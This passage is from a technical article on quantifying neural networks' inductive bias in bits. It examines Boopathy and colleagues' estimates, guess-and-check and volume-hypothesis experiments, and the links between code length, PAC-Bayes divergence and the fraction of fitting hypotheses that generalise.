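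The proof doesn't require the training and test inputs to come from the same distribution. If the two distributions are far apart, W(p, q) is large and the bound rises.

The bound can be exact. Let the hypotheses be f(x; θ) = θx with θ between −1 and 1, and let the true function be zero everywhere. The only training input is 0, so every hypothesis fits the training data. If test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, the test error is |θ|/2. Both constants are 1 and W(p, q) is ½, so the bound is based on the fraction of hypotheses with |θ| ≤ 2ε. These are exactly the hypotheses with test error at most ε. For ε = 0.05 they make up a tenth of the space, which corresponds to 3.3 bits of inductive bias.

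Adding a second parameter, also between −1 and 1, that has no effect on the function leaves the measure at 3.3 bits, because a tenth of the hypotheses still generalise. But the theorem's bound is now based only on the parameter pairs inside a circle of radius 0.1 around the origin. The circle covers 0.8% of the square of possible pairs, so the bound rises to 7.0 bits. Each further parameter with no effect would widen the gap. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so distance in parameter space can greatly overstate how hard it is to find good functions.

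### Approximations that make the bound computable

Calculating the bound requires the size and shape of the set of interpolating hypotheses. Boopathy and colleagues approximate both for a classification task with d classes and n training examples.

1. The images of each class lie on their own sphere of radius r. Each sphere has m dimensions, just as the surface of a ball has two. This intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. It is far smaller than the number of pixels, and the team estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images.
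2. The hypothesis space contains every function on these spheres made of waves with a frequency of at most M = 2πr/δ. Here δ is the smallest distance between images of different classes, so the hypotheses can change about as quickly as the task requires. With K as the largest whole number for which √(K(K + m − 1)) ≤ M, the number of waves on each sphere is E = C(m + K − 1, m) + C(m + K, m).
3. A hypothesis has d outputs on each of d spheres, and each wave has a coefficient with a real and an imaginary part. That makes 2d²E parameters. (For real-valued outputs the two parts are not independent, so this counts about twice as many parameters as necessary.)
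4. Each training example fixes d outputs and so removes d dimensions, which leaves D = 2d²E − nd.
5. If b is the largest size of an output, the coefficients form a vector of length at most bd. The team therefore treat the interpolating set as a D-dimensional disc of radius bd. The fraction of the disc within a distance ρ of θ* is (ρ/bd)^D.
6. Dividing the spheres into n equal cubes, one around each training point, gives W(p, q) ≈ c r n^(−1/m), where c = √(m/6) × [2dπ^((m+1)/2) / Γ((m+1)/2)]^(1/m) and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.
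7. The steepest wave gives L_f ≈ K√d / r.

The large numbers first appear in step 5. If the good region's radius is a tenth of the disc's, the region fills a tenth of the disc in one dimension, which gives an inductive bias of 3.3 bits. In 100 dimensions it fills 0.1¹⁰⁰ of the disc, which gives 100 × log₂ 10 = 332 bits. In general, the inductive bias is the number of dimensions times log₂ of the ratio of the disc's radius to the good region's.

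Substituting steps 6 and 7 into the theorem gives ρ = (ε/L_ℓ) n^(1/m) / (cK√d). The radius r cancels here and survives only through K. Then −D log₂(ρ/bd) gives the closed form:

Ĩ ≈ (2d²E − nd) × log₂[ b c K d^(3/2) L_ℓ / (ε n^(1/m)) ]

The first factor is the number of free dimensions and the second is the number of bits for each.

Step 6 has some empirical support. On spheres of 3 to 19 dimensions, Boopathy and colleagues found that the logarithm of the Wasserstein distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of n, as the formula predicts. In high dimensions, however, the distances were larger than a straight-line fit would give.

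Step 7 is weaker because it limits the slope of each wave separately, while a hypothesis can combine many waves whose slopes add up at one point. On a circle of radius 1 with K = 10 and one output, the approximation gives L_f = 10, but the smallest constant that satisfies the theorem's condition is about 28. The closed form can therefore fall below the theorem's upper bound. For ImageNet, correcting this would add roughly 50 bits per dimension to the 25 in the published estimate.

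The estimates also use a classification error rate in place of ε/L_ℓ, although the theorem doesn't apply to classification error. The theorem requires a loss that is a function of the difference between two outputs and has a limited slope, but a wrong label counts as one error however far the output was from the right one. "At 1% error" therefore indicates only roughly how close the outputs must be.

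### Estimates for images, alphabets and control tasks

| Task | Intrinsic dimension m | Class distance δ | Target error | Estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 | 2.4 | 0.1% | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 19 | 1.6 | 1% | 1 × 10³¹ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 27 | 2.8 | 1% | 3 × 10³² |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | 48 | 65 | 10% | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |
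| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | – | – | 1% | about 10¹⁴⁵ |

The order of the image tasks matches most people's sense of their difficulty. Omniglot's position is less intuitive, since its images are simple pen strokes. In this version of the task, the learner receives one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to classify further images of them. The function it must learn takes the 20 images as input and returns a classifier. The input can vary in every way the 20 images can, and the output contains every coefficient of the classifier, so both factors in the closed form become enormous.

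Estimates for control tasks, in which a program steers a simulated robot, fell in the same range as those for the image tasks. In one experiment, a cart had to keep a pole upright. When readings of the pole's angle and speed are noisy, the controller has to combine several readings, each of which adds two dimensions to the input. The estimated inductive bias rises exponentially with the number of readings.

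Boopathy and colleagues give two sets of figures for ImageNet. Their main text and their table of architectures give values around 10⁴¹ bits, but an appendix gives 2.48 × 10⁴³ at 10% error. The appendix's exponent is almost certainly a misprint. The table lists 2.461 × 10⁴¹ bits for a vision transformer with an error rate of about 11.5%, and in the closed form, lowering the error from 11.5% to 10% raises the estimate by less than 1%, to 2.48 × 10⁴¹. (Another appendix gives 3.55 × 10⁴¹, which has the same exponent but doesn't fit the other figures.)

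The closed form also reproduces this value. With K = 70, each sphere has 5.0 × 10³³ waves, and the hypothesis space has 10⁴⁰ dimensions. Each dimension contributes about 25 bits: 14.9 from the number of classes, 6.1 from K, 3.3 from the target error and 1.0 from c, minus 0.4 for the 1.28 million training images. The product is 2.5 × 10⁴¹ bits.

### Dimension and resolution

The number of waves grows rapidly with the intrinsic dimension. With K = 10, a circle has 21, the surface of a ball has 121, and a 14-dimensional sphere has 2.8 million. The number grows this fast because each added dimension multiplies the number of places where a hypothesis could behave differently. For example, describing a function by its values on a grid with 10 cells per dimension takes 10 numbers on a line but 10¹⁴ in 14 dimensions. When M is much larger than m, E grows roughly as M^m, which is exponential in the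 dimension m but only polynomial in the resolution M.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to add dimensions of variation, for instance with input noise, rather than finer detail. In a 2023 talk, Akhilan Boopathy described the intrinsic dimension as the main influence on the scale of the results. But this is not always true at the published settings. For ImageNet, where K is 70 and m is 48, ten more dimensions would multiply the estimate by about 360, while doubling δ would cut it from 10⁴¹ to about 10²⁸ bits.

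Resolution also accounts for most of the difference between MNIST and SVHN, because SVHN's classes are closer together relative to the spread of its images. MNIST's estimate corresponds to a maximum frequency of about 44. A 19-dimensional task with that maximum frequency and SVHN's other settings would need about 10¹⁸ bits, compared with the 10³¹ reported for SVHN. The distance between classes depends on the closest pair of images with different labels, so a few mislabelled or nearly identical images could change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

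Boopathy and colleagues estimate that classifying two MNIST digits at once requires between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ bits of inductive bias, ten orders of magnitude more than classifying one digit. Each label depends on only one of the digits, so someone who knows this can solve the two problems separately. But the hypothesis space also contains every way in which the first label could depend on the second digit, and functions that treat the digits separately are a tiny part of it. The researchers suggest that neural networks may supply so much bias by splitting inputs into parts with fewer dimensions.

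### Why more data barely reduces the estimate

ImageNet's training images fix about 1.3 billion of the 10⁴⁰ dimensions, too few to visibly affect the total. They also reduce the distance between training and test inputs, but only in proportion to n^(−1/48), where n is the number of images. A million times as many images would reduce the estimate by 0.4 bits per dimension, or 1.7%. In the same talk, Boopathy showed the ImageNet estimate falling from 2.5 × 10⁴¹ to 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bits as the training set grew by many orders of magnitude. Several audience members found this hard to reconcile with the experience that more data helps.

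This is because an example constrains a hypothesis only near that example unless the hypothesis space links distant inputs. Two points determine a straight line everywhere, but in a hypothesis space of 10⁴⁰ dimensions, a million photographs leave the function almost entirely undetermined. Real networks learn a great deal from extra data because their bias links distant images, and the estimate deliberately excludes that bias.

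Boopathy and colleagues calculate that covering ImageNet's manifold closely enough to generalise without strong bias would take about 10¹⁵³ images, and that even this many would only halve the required bias. That extrapolation conflicts with their own parameter count. The number of free dimensions, 2d²E − nd, reaches zero at about 10³⁷ images, after which the training set should leave only one hypothesis and the measure should be zero. (The 10¹⁵³ figure also uses raw pixel values of up to 255, whereas the estimate of 10⁴¹ bits implies a sphere about 100 times smaller, so the two calculations apparently use different scales.)

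A sudden fall to zero is possible in other models too. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) proves, under assumptions about the model and the inputs, that a randomly drawn interpolator has zero test error with probability 1 once the training set reaches a size that depends on the dimensions of the model's parameter sets. The specification measure is then zero for any target error, because almost every hypothesis that fits the data is equivalent to the true function.

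### Why the numbers are so large

The code that defines and trains an image classifier might take up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, so it can't contain 10⁴¹ bits of bias in the sense that a message contains bits. The two figures are compatible because they are measured against different priors. The 10⁴¹ estimate starts from a uniform distribution over all the waves' coefficients, under which almost every function is a patternless mixture that no computer could store. A programming language gives short descriptions to a very different set of functions. Boopathy similarly said in the talk that much of the bias comes from using ordinary computers and programs of reasonable length, before anyone chooses an architecture.

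An audience member argued that functions computable in a reasonable time can be built from simpler functions of a few variables each, and that using a space of such functions would reduce the estimates by many orders of magnitude. Another objected that setting the maximum frequency from the distance between classes is circular, because the data then determine the hypothesis space used to evaluate them. Boopathy replied that the measure is meant to describe the data set, and that without some limit the answer would be infinite. That reply justifies having a limit, but it doesn't show that this limit is comparable across tasks. The estimates for an easy task and a hard one may differ mainly because their hypothesis spaces differ in size.

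Apart from δ, the closed form doesn't depend on the labels, so within a fixed hypothesis space even a constant or random target gets the same score as the real one. The theorem depends on the true function through the hypotheses near θ*, but treating the interpolating set as a uniform disc removes any effect of that function's location in the space.

Boopathy and colleagues present their estimates as a guide to trends rather than as precise values. The ranking of image tasks may hold under better approximations, but the totals mean little without reference to the hypothesis space. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier figures as upper bounds. Its sampling method, used with different hypothesis spaces, gives fewer than 3,000 bits for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an easier version of Omniglot.

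## Estimating the fraction of fitting hypotheses that generalise

The specification measure is minus the logarithm of a fraction, which an analyst could estimate by drawing a million hypotheses that fit the training data, testing each one, and counting how many have an error below the chosen level. A million is about 2²⁰, so if the measure is 20 bits, the analyst can expect one success. If it is 2,500 bits, every draw will fail. After a million failures, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than three in a million fitting hypotheses generalise, which puts the measure above 18 bits, and raising that bound by one bit takes twice as many draws.

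An analyst can get around this in two ways. One is to draw ordinary hypotheses and extrapolate from their test errors to errors far lower than any in the sample. The other is to steer a search towards rare hypotheses while keeping track of how rare they are.

### Sampling fitted hypotheses and extrapolating

In their 2024 paper, Boopathy and colleagues extrapolate, and they also replace the uniform distribution of the 2023 definition with p_h, which can be any distribution over fitted hypotheses, including the distribution of networks that a training algorithm produces. The measure then counts only the bias still needed beyond any preference built into p_h.

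Their first hypothesis space is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) sets how closely the outputs at x and x′ vary together. The method has four steps.

1. Condition the process on the training inputs X and labels Y. The predictions on the test inputs X̄ are still Gaussian, with mean K(X̄, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y and covariance K(X̄, X̄) − K(X̄, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, X̄).
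2. Draw standard normal numbers, multiply them by the square root of that covariance matrix and add the mean. Each draw gives the test predictions of one fitted function, without anyone having to write the function down.
3. Compute the mean squared error of each draw, and fit a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution to these errors. This is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables that may have non-zero means, and the fit has three adjustable numbers.
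4. Read off the probability that the fitted curve assigns to errors below the target ε.

The team drew 100,000 functions for each task. They inverted the matrices approximately, using gradient descent and stopping it early, so the sampled functions may not fit the training data exactly. On MNIST, though, the distribution of errors hardly changed between 5 and 15 passes through the data.

The second hypothesis space consists of trained neural networks. The team trained 100 fully connected networks, each with nine layers of 512 units, using different random starting weights and example orders. They then fitted the same kind of curve to the 100 test errors.

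| Task | Kernel space, bits | Trained networks, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (5 characters, one example of each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The target errors for the image tasks are the same as in 2023. Taken literally, 37.6 bits means that one training run in 200 billion would reach the MNIST target. The order of the tasks is the same in both columns and in the 2023 estimates. Boopathy and colleagues say the figure for Omniglot is high because the answer depends on how a new image relates to the five examples, and nothing in a plain network favours functions of that kind.

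They conclude that choosing neural networks at all provides much more bias than choosing one architecture over another. On MNIST the gap between the two columns is about 2,530 bits. But the kernel samples are random functions that fit the data, while the network samples came from Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The gap therefore combines the bias of the architecture with the bias of the optimiser.

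The kernel also skews the comparison. It is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two images, so it falls off quickly. In the 2023 paper, the closest MNIST images of different classes were 2.4 apart. If the pixels are on the same scale here, the kernel at that distance is 0.056, and knowing the label of one such image reduces the variance of the prediction for the other by 0.3%. Most functions in this space therefore treat most images almost separately. If predictions for different test images were fully independent, doubling the number of test images would double the number of bits. The test sets for Omniglot and the pendulum had 100 examples, and larger ones could have given larger figures.

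### What the error theorem guarantees

A sample of 100,000 can directly reveal about 17 bits of rarity, and a sample of 100 fewer than 7. Nearly all of the 2,568 bits for MNIST therefore come from the shape of the fitted curve. Boopathy and colleagues support the extrapolation with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − σ, the error in the estimate is at most

ξ_h + ξ_l + (κ/N) √(r log(2r/σ))

where N is the number of samples, r is the number of moments (such as the mean and variance) that determine the curve, and κ is a constant. The term ξ_h allows for sampling from a slightly wrong distribution. The term ξ_l is the largest gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the true distribution of test errors and the closest curve of the chosen type.

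That largest gap covers all error levels, including those no sample reached. If the curve overestimates the fraction of good hypotheses by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ξ_l is at least 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees an accurate tail only if we assume the curve is accurate there.

There is a partial argument for the chi-squared shape in the kernel space, where the squared error is a sum of squared normal variables, each with its own weight. The fitted curve gives them all the same weight, which can cause large errors in the tail. Suppose the error is the sum of 1,000 squared standard normal variables, of which 100 have weight 1 and 900 have weight 0.01. A chi-squared curve with the same mean and variance has about 119 degrees of freedom (the number of equally weighted terms), and a histogram of samples would match the curve closely. At 1% of the average error, the curve gives 314 bits,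 but the correct answer is about 1,290, because an error that small requires all 900 low-weight terms to be small as well. For trained networks, there is no derivation of the chi-squared shape.

The numerical method adds another error. To compute the tail of the curve, the team used a 1959 approximation by Munuswamy Sankaran that works well near the centre. For an ordinary chi-squared distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom, the probability of a value below one thousandth of the mean corresponds to about 4,270 bits, but the approximation gives 2,630. The approximation can never give more than about 3,245 bits for that distribution, although the true figure grows without bound as the target error shrinks. The effect on the published estimates depends on the fitted degrees of freedom, but an upper limit of this kind could partly explain why the estimates for three quite different tasks all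 fall between 2,500 and 2,900 bits.

The last term of the bound is also too small. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to an average of N samples, but puts N² in the exponent where the inequality has N. With this corrected, the term shrinks as 1/√N, so going from 100 samples to 100,000 reduces it by a factor of 32 instead of 1,000. The theorem also assumes that errors have an upper limit, but a chi-squared distribution has none.

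Sampling error alone is considerable for the networks. Even if the test errors exactly follow a chi-squared distribution, 100 samples determine its degrees of freedom only to within about 14%. The number of bits in the far tail is roughly proportional to the degrees of freedom, so the Omniglot estimate is uncertain by about 270 bits. The smaller estimates are more trustworthy because they involve less extrapolation.

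### Crediting bits to an architecture

Both papers also use the measure to compare architectures. Boopathy and colleagues take a model's published test error, insert it as the error level ε, and credit the model with the resulting number of bits. Boopathy and colleagues did this in 2023 with their closed-form estimate:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 10³² bits | ImageNet, 10⁴¹ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.250 | 2.063 |
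| AlexNet (an early deep convolutional network) | 2.709 | 2.290 |
| ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) | 3.195 | 2.362 |
| ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer) | 3.513 | 2.461 |

The calculation depends on the model only through its test error, so two models with the same error on the same task get the same number of bits, even if one relies on convolutions and the other on data augmentation. The large vision transformer was pretrained on hundreds of millions of additional images, and the calculation attributes the benefit of those images to its architecture.

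Halving the test error adds one bit for each free dimension of the hypothesis space, or 10⁴⁰ bits on ImageNet. By the same formula, a classifier that got every ImageNet image wrong would still receive about 2.15 × 10⁴¹ bits, 87% of the vision transformer's total. The published figure for the linear classifier is even lower than this. No error rate can produce such a figure, so it is probably a mistake. Boopathy and colleagues observe that switching to a better architecture adds more bits on more complex tasks, and say that complex tasks extract more of a model's bias. The formula makes this pattern almost inevitable, because it multiplies any improvement by a number of dimensions that depends on the task.

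In 2024 the team repeated the calculation with trained fully connected networks as the hypothesis space, and the credits fell to between zero and a few thousand bits. On SVHN, AlexNet was credited with 67.5 bits and DenseNet, a more accurate convolutional network, with 507.1. On MNIST, LeNet-5 was credited with zero bits, compared with 9 × 10¹⁵ in 2023. Its performance was the same, but the 2024 calculation compares it with other trained networks, while the 2023 calculation compared it with arbitrary functions of limited frequency.

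iMAML and MT-net, two methods for learning from a few examples, both received an estimate of 2,500 bits of inductive bias on Omniglot. The 2024 paper comments that models trained on the same task provide similar amounts of bias because they generalise similarly. This follows from how the measure is constructed, so it isn't a finding about the models.

Boopathy and colleagues fitted the curve to mean squared errors but inserted classification error rates into it, so the zeros may not show that random members of the hypothesis space outperform the model, as they conclude. A network that outputs 0.1 for each of ten classes, whatever the image, is no better than guessing, but its mean squared error is 0.09 if averaged over all ten outputs. On this scale it beats a classifier that gets 10% of images wrong. AlexNet's zero on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect this mismatch and not a lack of useful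 bias.

### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check can separate the bias of an architecture from that of its optimiser, which the fitted-curve method can't do when the optimiser produces the samples. It draws all the weights of a network at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) points out that this is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. The fraction of accepted networks that generalise therefore directly estimates the fraction in the specification measure, with the weight distribution as the prior. The paper also proves that accepted networks usually generalise if a narrow enough network generated the labels.

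In 2023 Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check to argue for what they called the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. If this is true, SGD doesn't need a bias towards solutions that generalise well, because most of the solutions available to it already do.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison. They trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart using 16 MNIST images, and collected 2,000 LeNet networks by each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD and guess-and-check had almost the same average test accuracy (83.6% and 82.8%). With starting weights on a standard, smaller scale, SGD reached 96.3%.

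This happens because large weights give large outputs, so as soon as a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. SGD then stops improving the network while some images are still close to the decision boundary. Guess-and-check is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by a positive number doesn't change which class has the larger output.

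Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the data perfectly, and SGD improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. They conclude that the best-generalising functions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Still, the random LeNets that fitted the 16 training images were right 83% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. SGD accounted for a further 13 percentage points in this experiment.

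Widening the networks improved SGD's results but barely changed those of guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Deepening the networks worsened guess-and-check's results and did not improve SGD's, which they attribute to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had found that width also helps guess-and-check, but they compared networks at equal values of a training loss normalised by the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead normalised the loss by how steeply a network's output changes with its input, the trend reversed. They therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

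Theoretical results on depth are different. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proved that guess-and-check generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases. Peleg and Hein had suggested that depth might help guess-and-check given enough data, but could not test this.

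Guess-and-check is hard to scale because the number of attempts it needs can grow rapidly with the number of training examples. A function that labels images by coin tosses fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. The method scales better in models with simpler structure. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* collected 1,000 random linear networks per setting, all with a training loss below 0.01. Their test losses fell close to zero by the sample size that the theorem predicts. The paper avoided SGD in these experiments because it might favour some fitting networks over others.

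### Estimating volumes with methods from physics

Physicists face the same counting problem when they want to know how many arrangements of atoms have a given energy. Some arrangements can be too rare to find by random sampling. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, finds them by walking from one arrangement to the next. Suppose each step up in test accuracy makes networks ten times rarer. After ten steps, random sampling would need ten billion draws to find one network, but the algorithm can reach one by estimating ten ratios of ten to one. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the algorithm to a small network that had to separate two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. Among networks with no training errors, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it rose with depth.

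Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks, including MNIST. They treated the weights as the positions of particles and simulated their motion with molecular dynamics. From the simulation they estimated the entropy of each combination of training loss and test performance, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces it. At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. According to the abstract of the journal version (2026), this advantage is larger in narrower networks.

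This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set was responsible, and tested sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set with pictures of clothing, and three small convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights. Each weight was either +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is simply the number of networks in it. Their version of the Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

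1. Start from some network, with the same initial guess for g at every combination of A and Q.
2. Propose a new network by flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, and measure its accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. The walk thus favours combinations that currently seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7. This discourages the walk from returning to places it has often visited.
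5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

If the walk spends equal time at every combination, the estimates of g must be proportional to the true numbers of networks, since any error would make the walk visit some combinations more often than others. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

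The table shows the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit the training set, and the average test accuracy after training by gradient descent on the full data set (GD) and by SGD. All figures are for the smallest of the three networks.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion, random | Fashion, GD | Fashion, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
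| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Averaged over all three networks and both data sets, GD's advantage over random sampling fell from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. SGD's advantage fell from 23 points to 10 and then 8.5.

### Whether sample size reconciles the results

Pakman and colleagues propose that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce. As data accumulate, the networks that fit them become more alike, and a typical one approaches the accuracy that gradient descent achieves. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 images, found a large advantage for SGD.

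Sample size explains the results of Yang and colleagues less well. Pakman and colleagues place those experiments, in which random networks generally beat SGD, in a "high sample regime". But in their own experiments, the advantage of gradient methods shrank without disappearing, and with 600 images it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 percentage points. Sample size may be only part of the explanation, because the two studies also differ in other ways. The weights were continuous in one study and binary in the other. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which requires confident predictions, while Pakman and colleagues required only that every training image be classified correctly.

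The trend depends on how one measures the advantage. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For the smallest network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as GD with 30 training images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by this ratio, GD's advantage grew, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Even in percentage points, the gap between SGD and random sampling widened slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six comparisons.

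The experiments conflict on width too. Pakman and colleagues found that the most common accuracy among random networks was higher for the wider network in five of six comparisons. Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect, and Yang and colleagues found a greater advantage in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the particular networks and data sets.

In principle, these experiments could yield the specification measure, because g(A, Q) gives the number of fitting networks at each level of test accuracy. But to save time, Pakman and colleagues estimated g only in a window ten percentage points wide around the peak. In 15 of their 18 comparisons, GD's accuracy was more than ten points above the peak, and so outside the window. The results show that random networks typically do worse than trained ones, but usually don't show how many bits it would take to find a random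 network as good as a trained one. They also show that the curve becomes more sharply peaked with more data, so networks that beat the typical accuracy by a fixed number of points become rarer, even as the typical accuracy rises.

### What the volumes can explain

Some researchers use "volume" for a different quantity. According to Pakman and colleagues, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study the volume of regions with low training error in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The volume hypothesis instead compares networks that generalise well with those that generalise badly, within the set that fits the data. For example, if 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ of all weight settings fit the training data and one in eight of those generalises, the specification measure is 3 bits. One trained network might lie in a region of low training loss that occupies 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of weight space. That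 volume gives a code length of 1,000 bits for naming the region, but we can't use it to work out what proportion of the other fitting networks would generalise.

Pakman and colleagues also object to using volume as a fundamental explanation of generalisation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". Saying that a random fitting network generalises because most fitting networks do only restates the observation. Which networks generalise also depends on the test distribution and the true function, not just the training set. In the modulo-19 example, the same 19 cubics fit the three points whether the truth is f₁ or f₂, but a different cubic is right in each case. Similarly, changing the labels of all the test images doesn't affect the volume of networks that fit the training set, but it may reduce the volume of those that generalise to almost nothing.

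They prefer to start from simplicity bias. Many different weight settings produce the same simple function, so random weights favour simple functions. This preference depends only on the architecture and the weight distribution, not on the task. If the true function is simple, networks that compute it or something close to it will occupy a large share of the fitting volume, so large volumes are a consequence of simplicity bias. The account still depends on real tasks having simple true functions, which simplicity bias can't establish.

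The measurements are useful despite this objection. A random network and a trained network are tested on the same distribution, so the difference in their accuracy reflects the optimiser, whatever makes either of them generalise. In the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, trained networks were more accurate than random ones in every comparison with a properly initialised optimiser, but random networks still did far better than guessing.

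## Converting between code length, PAC-Bayes complexity and the fraction that generalises

Suppose again that a fraction 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ of all weight settings fit the training data and that one in eight of those generalises. A random weight setting then fits the data and generalises with probability 2⁻⁹⁰³, which corresponds to 903 bits. Of these, 900 reflect how rarely the prior produces a hypothesis that fits the labels, and the other 3 are the specification measure.

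The same split works for any prior P. Let F be the set of hypotheses that fit every training label, and G the set with test error at most ε. By the definition of conditional probability, P(F and G) = P(F) × P(G | F), so

−log P(F and G) = −log P(F) − log P(G | F)

The last term is the specification measure. The term before it is both a code length and a KL divergence, so the equation connects all three measures.

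### Two readings of −log P(F)

The Bayesian mixture code has length −log₂ Σₕ P(h) p_h(y), where p_h(y) is the probability that h assigns to the whole list of labels y. If every hypothesis makes definite predictions, p_h(y) is 1 when h fits all the labels and 0 otherwise. The sum is then P(F), the total probability of the set F of hypotheses that fit, and the code length is −log₂ P(F) bits.

A prequential code has the same length if the learner predicts by Bayes's rule. If Fᵢ is the set of hypotheses that fit the first i labels, the learner gives label i the probability P(Fᵢ)/P(Fᵢ₋₁). The product of these ratios over the training set is P(F).

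For the KL divergence, take the posterior Q that Bayes's rule gives. It equals P(h)/P(F) inside F and zero outside. The ratio Q(h)/P(h) is therefore 1/P(F) for every hypothesis that fits, and its average logarithm is

KL(Q‖P) = −log P(F)

Any other posterior that lies entirely inside F has a larger divergence, because KL(Q‖P) = −log P(F) + KL(Q‖P(·|F)). Settling on one region of solutions therefore increases a learner's divergence, even if the solutions outside the region are just as good.

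Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, also give a guess-and-check interpretation. Suppose Alice and Bob share a random number generator that draws hypotheses from P. Alice can tell Bob which hypothesis is the first to fit by sending its position in the sequence. She needs 1/P(F) draws on average, so by Markov's inequality the position takes at most −log₂ P(F) + 10 bits in over 99.9% of cases.

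In the modulo-19 example, with f₁ as the true function and the only acceptable answer, the three observed labels give these figures:

| Hypothesis space (uniform prior) | Bits for the labels | Specification measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 12.7 | 68.0 | 80.7 |
| Cubics | 12.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Lines | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Rival cubics | 8.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

The labels have the same code length under the first two priors, but the specification measures differ by 64 bits. Code length alone therefore doesn't determine the specification measure.

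When only the true function is acceptable, the total is the code length of that function under the prior, however many labels the learner has seen. Each new label moves bits from one column to the other. With all functions allowed, it moves 4.2 bits. The specification measure for cubics reaches zero at the fourth label, and the remaining 15 labels take no bits to send.

### Conditions for the conversion

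The equation is a fact about probabilities and always holds when P(F) is positive. Reading its terms as the three measures requires three conditions.

**One common prior.** The 0.38 kilobytes of the compressed MNIST network and the 10¹⁶ bits of the closed-form estimate for MNIST come from different priors, so they cannot be added or subtracted. Boopathy and colleagues remark that a change of parameters can usually make a prior uniform. Requiring a uniform prior is therefore no real restriction, because the choice of parameters then expresses the assumptions that the choice of prior expressed before.

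**Noiseless labels.** If labels are noisy, the mixture code is as long as a variational code whose Q is the Bayes posterior. That length includes the KL term and the average number of bits needed to encode the labels given a hypothesis drawn from Q. With 1,000 two-class labels and a 10% chance that each is flipped, encoding the labels takes about 469 bits on average even given the true function. The true function also fits all 1,000 labels with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so it is almost certainly not in F.

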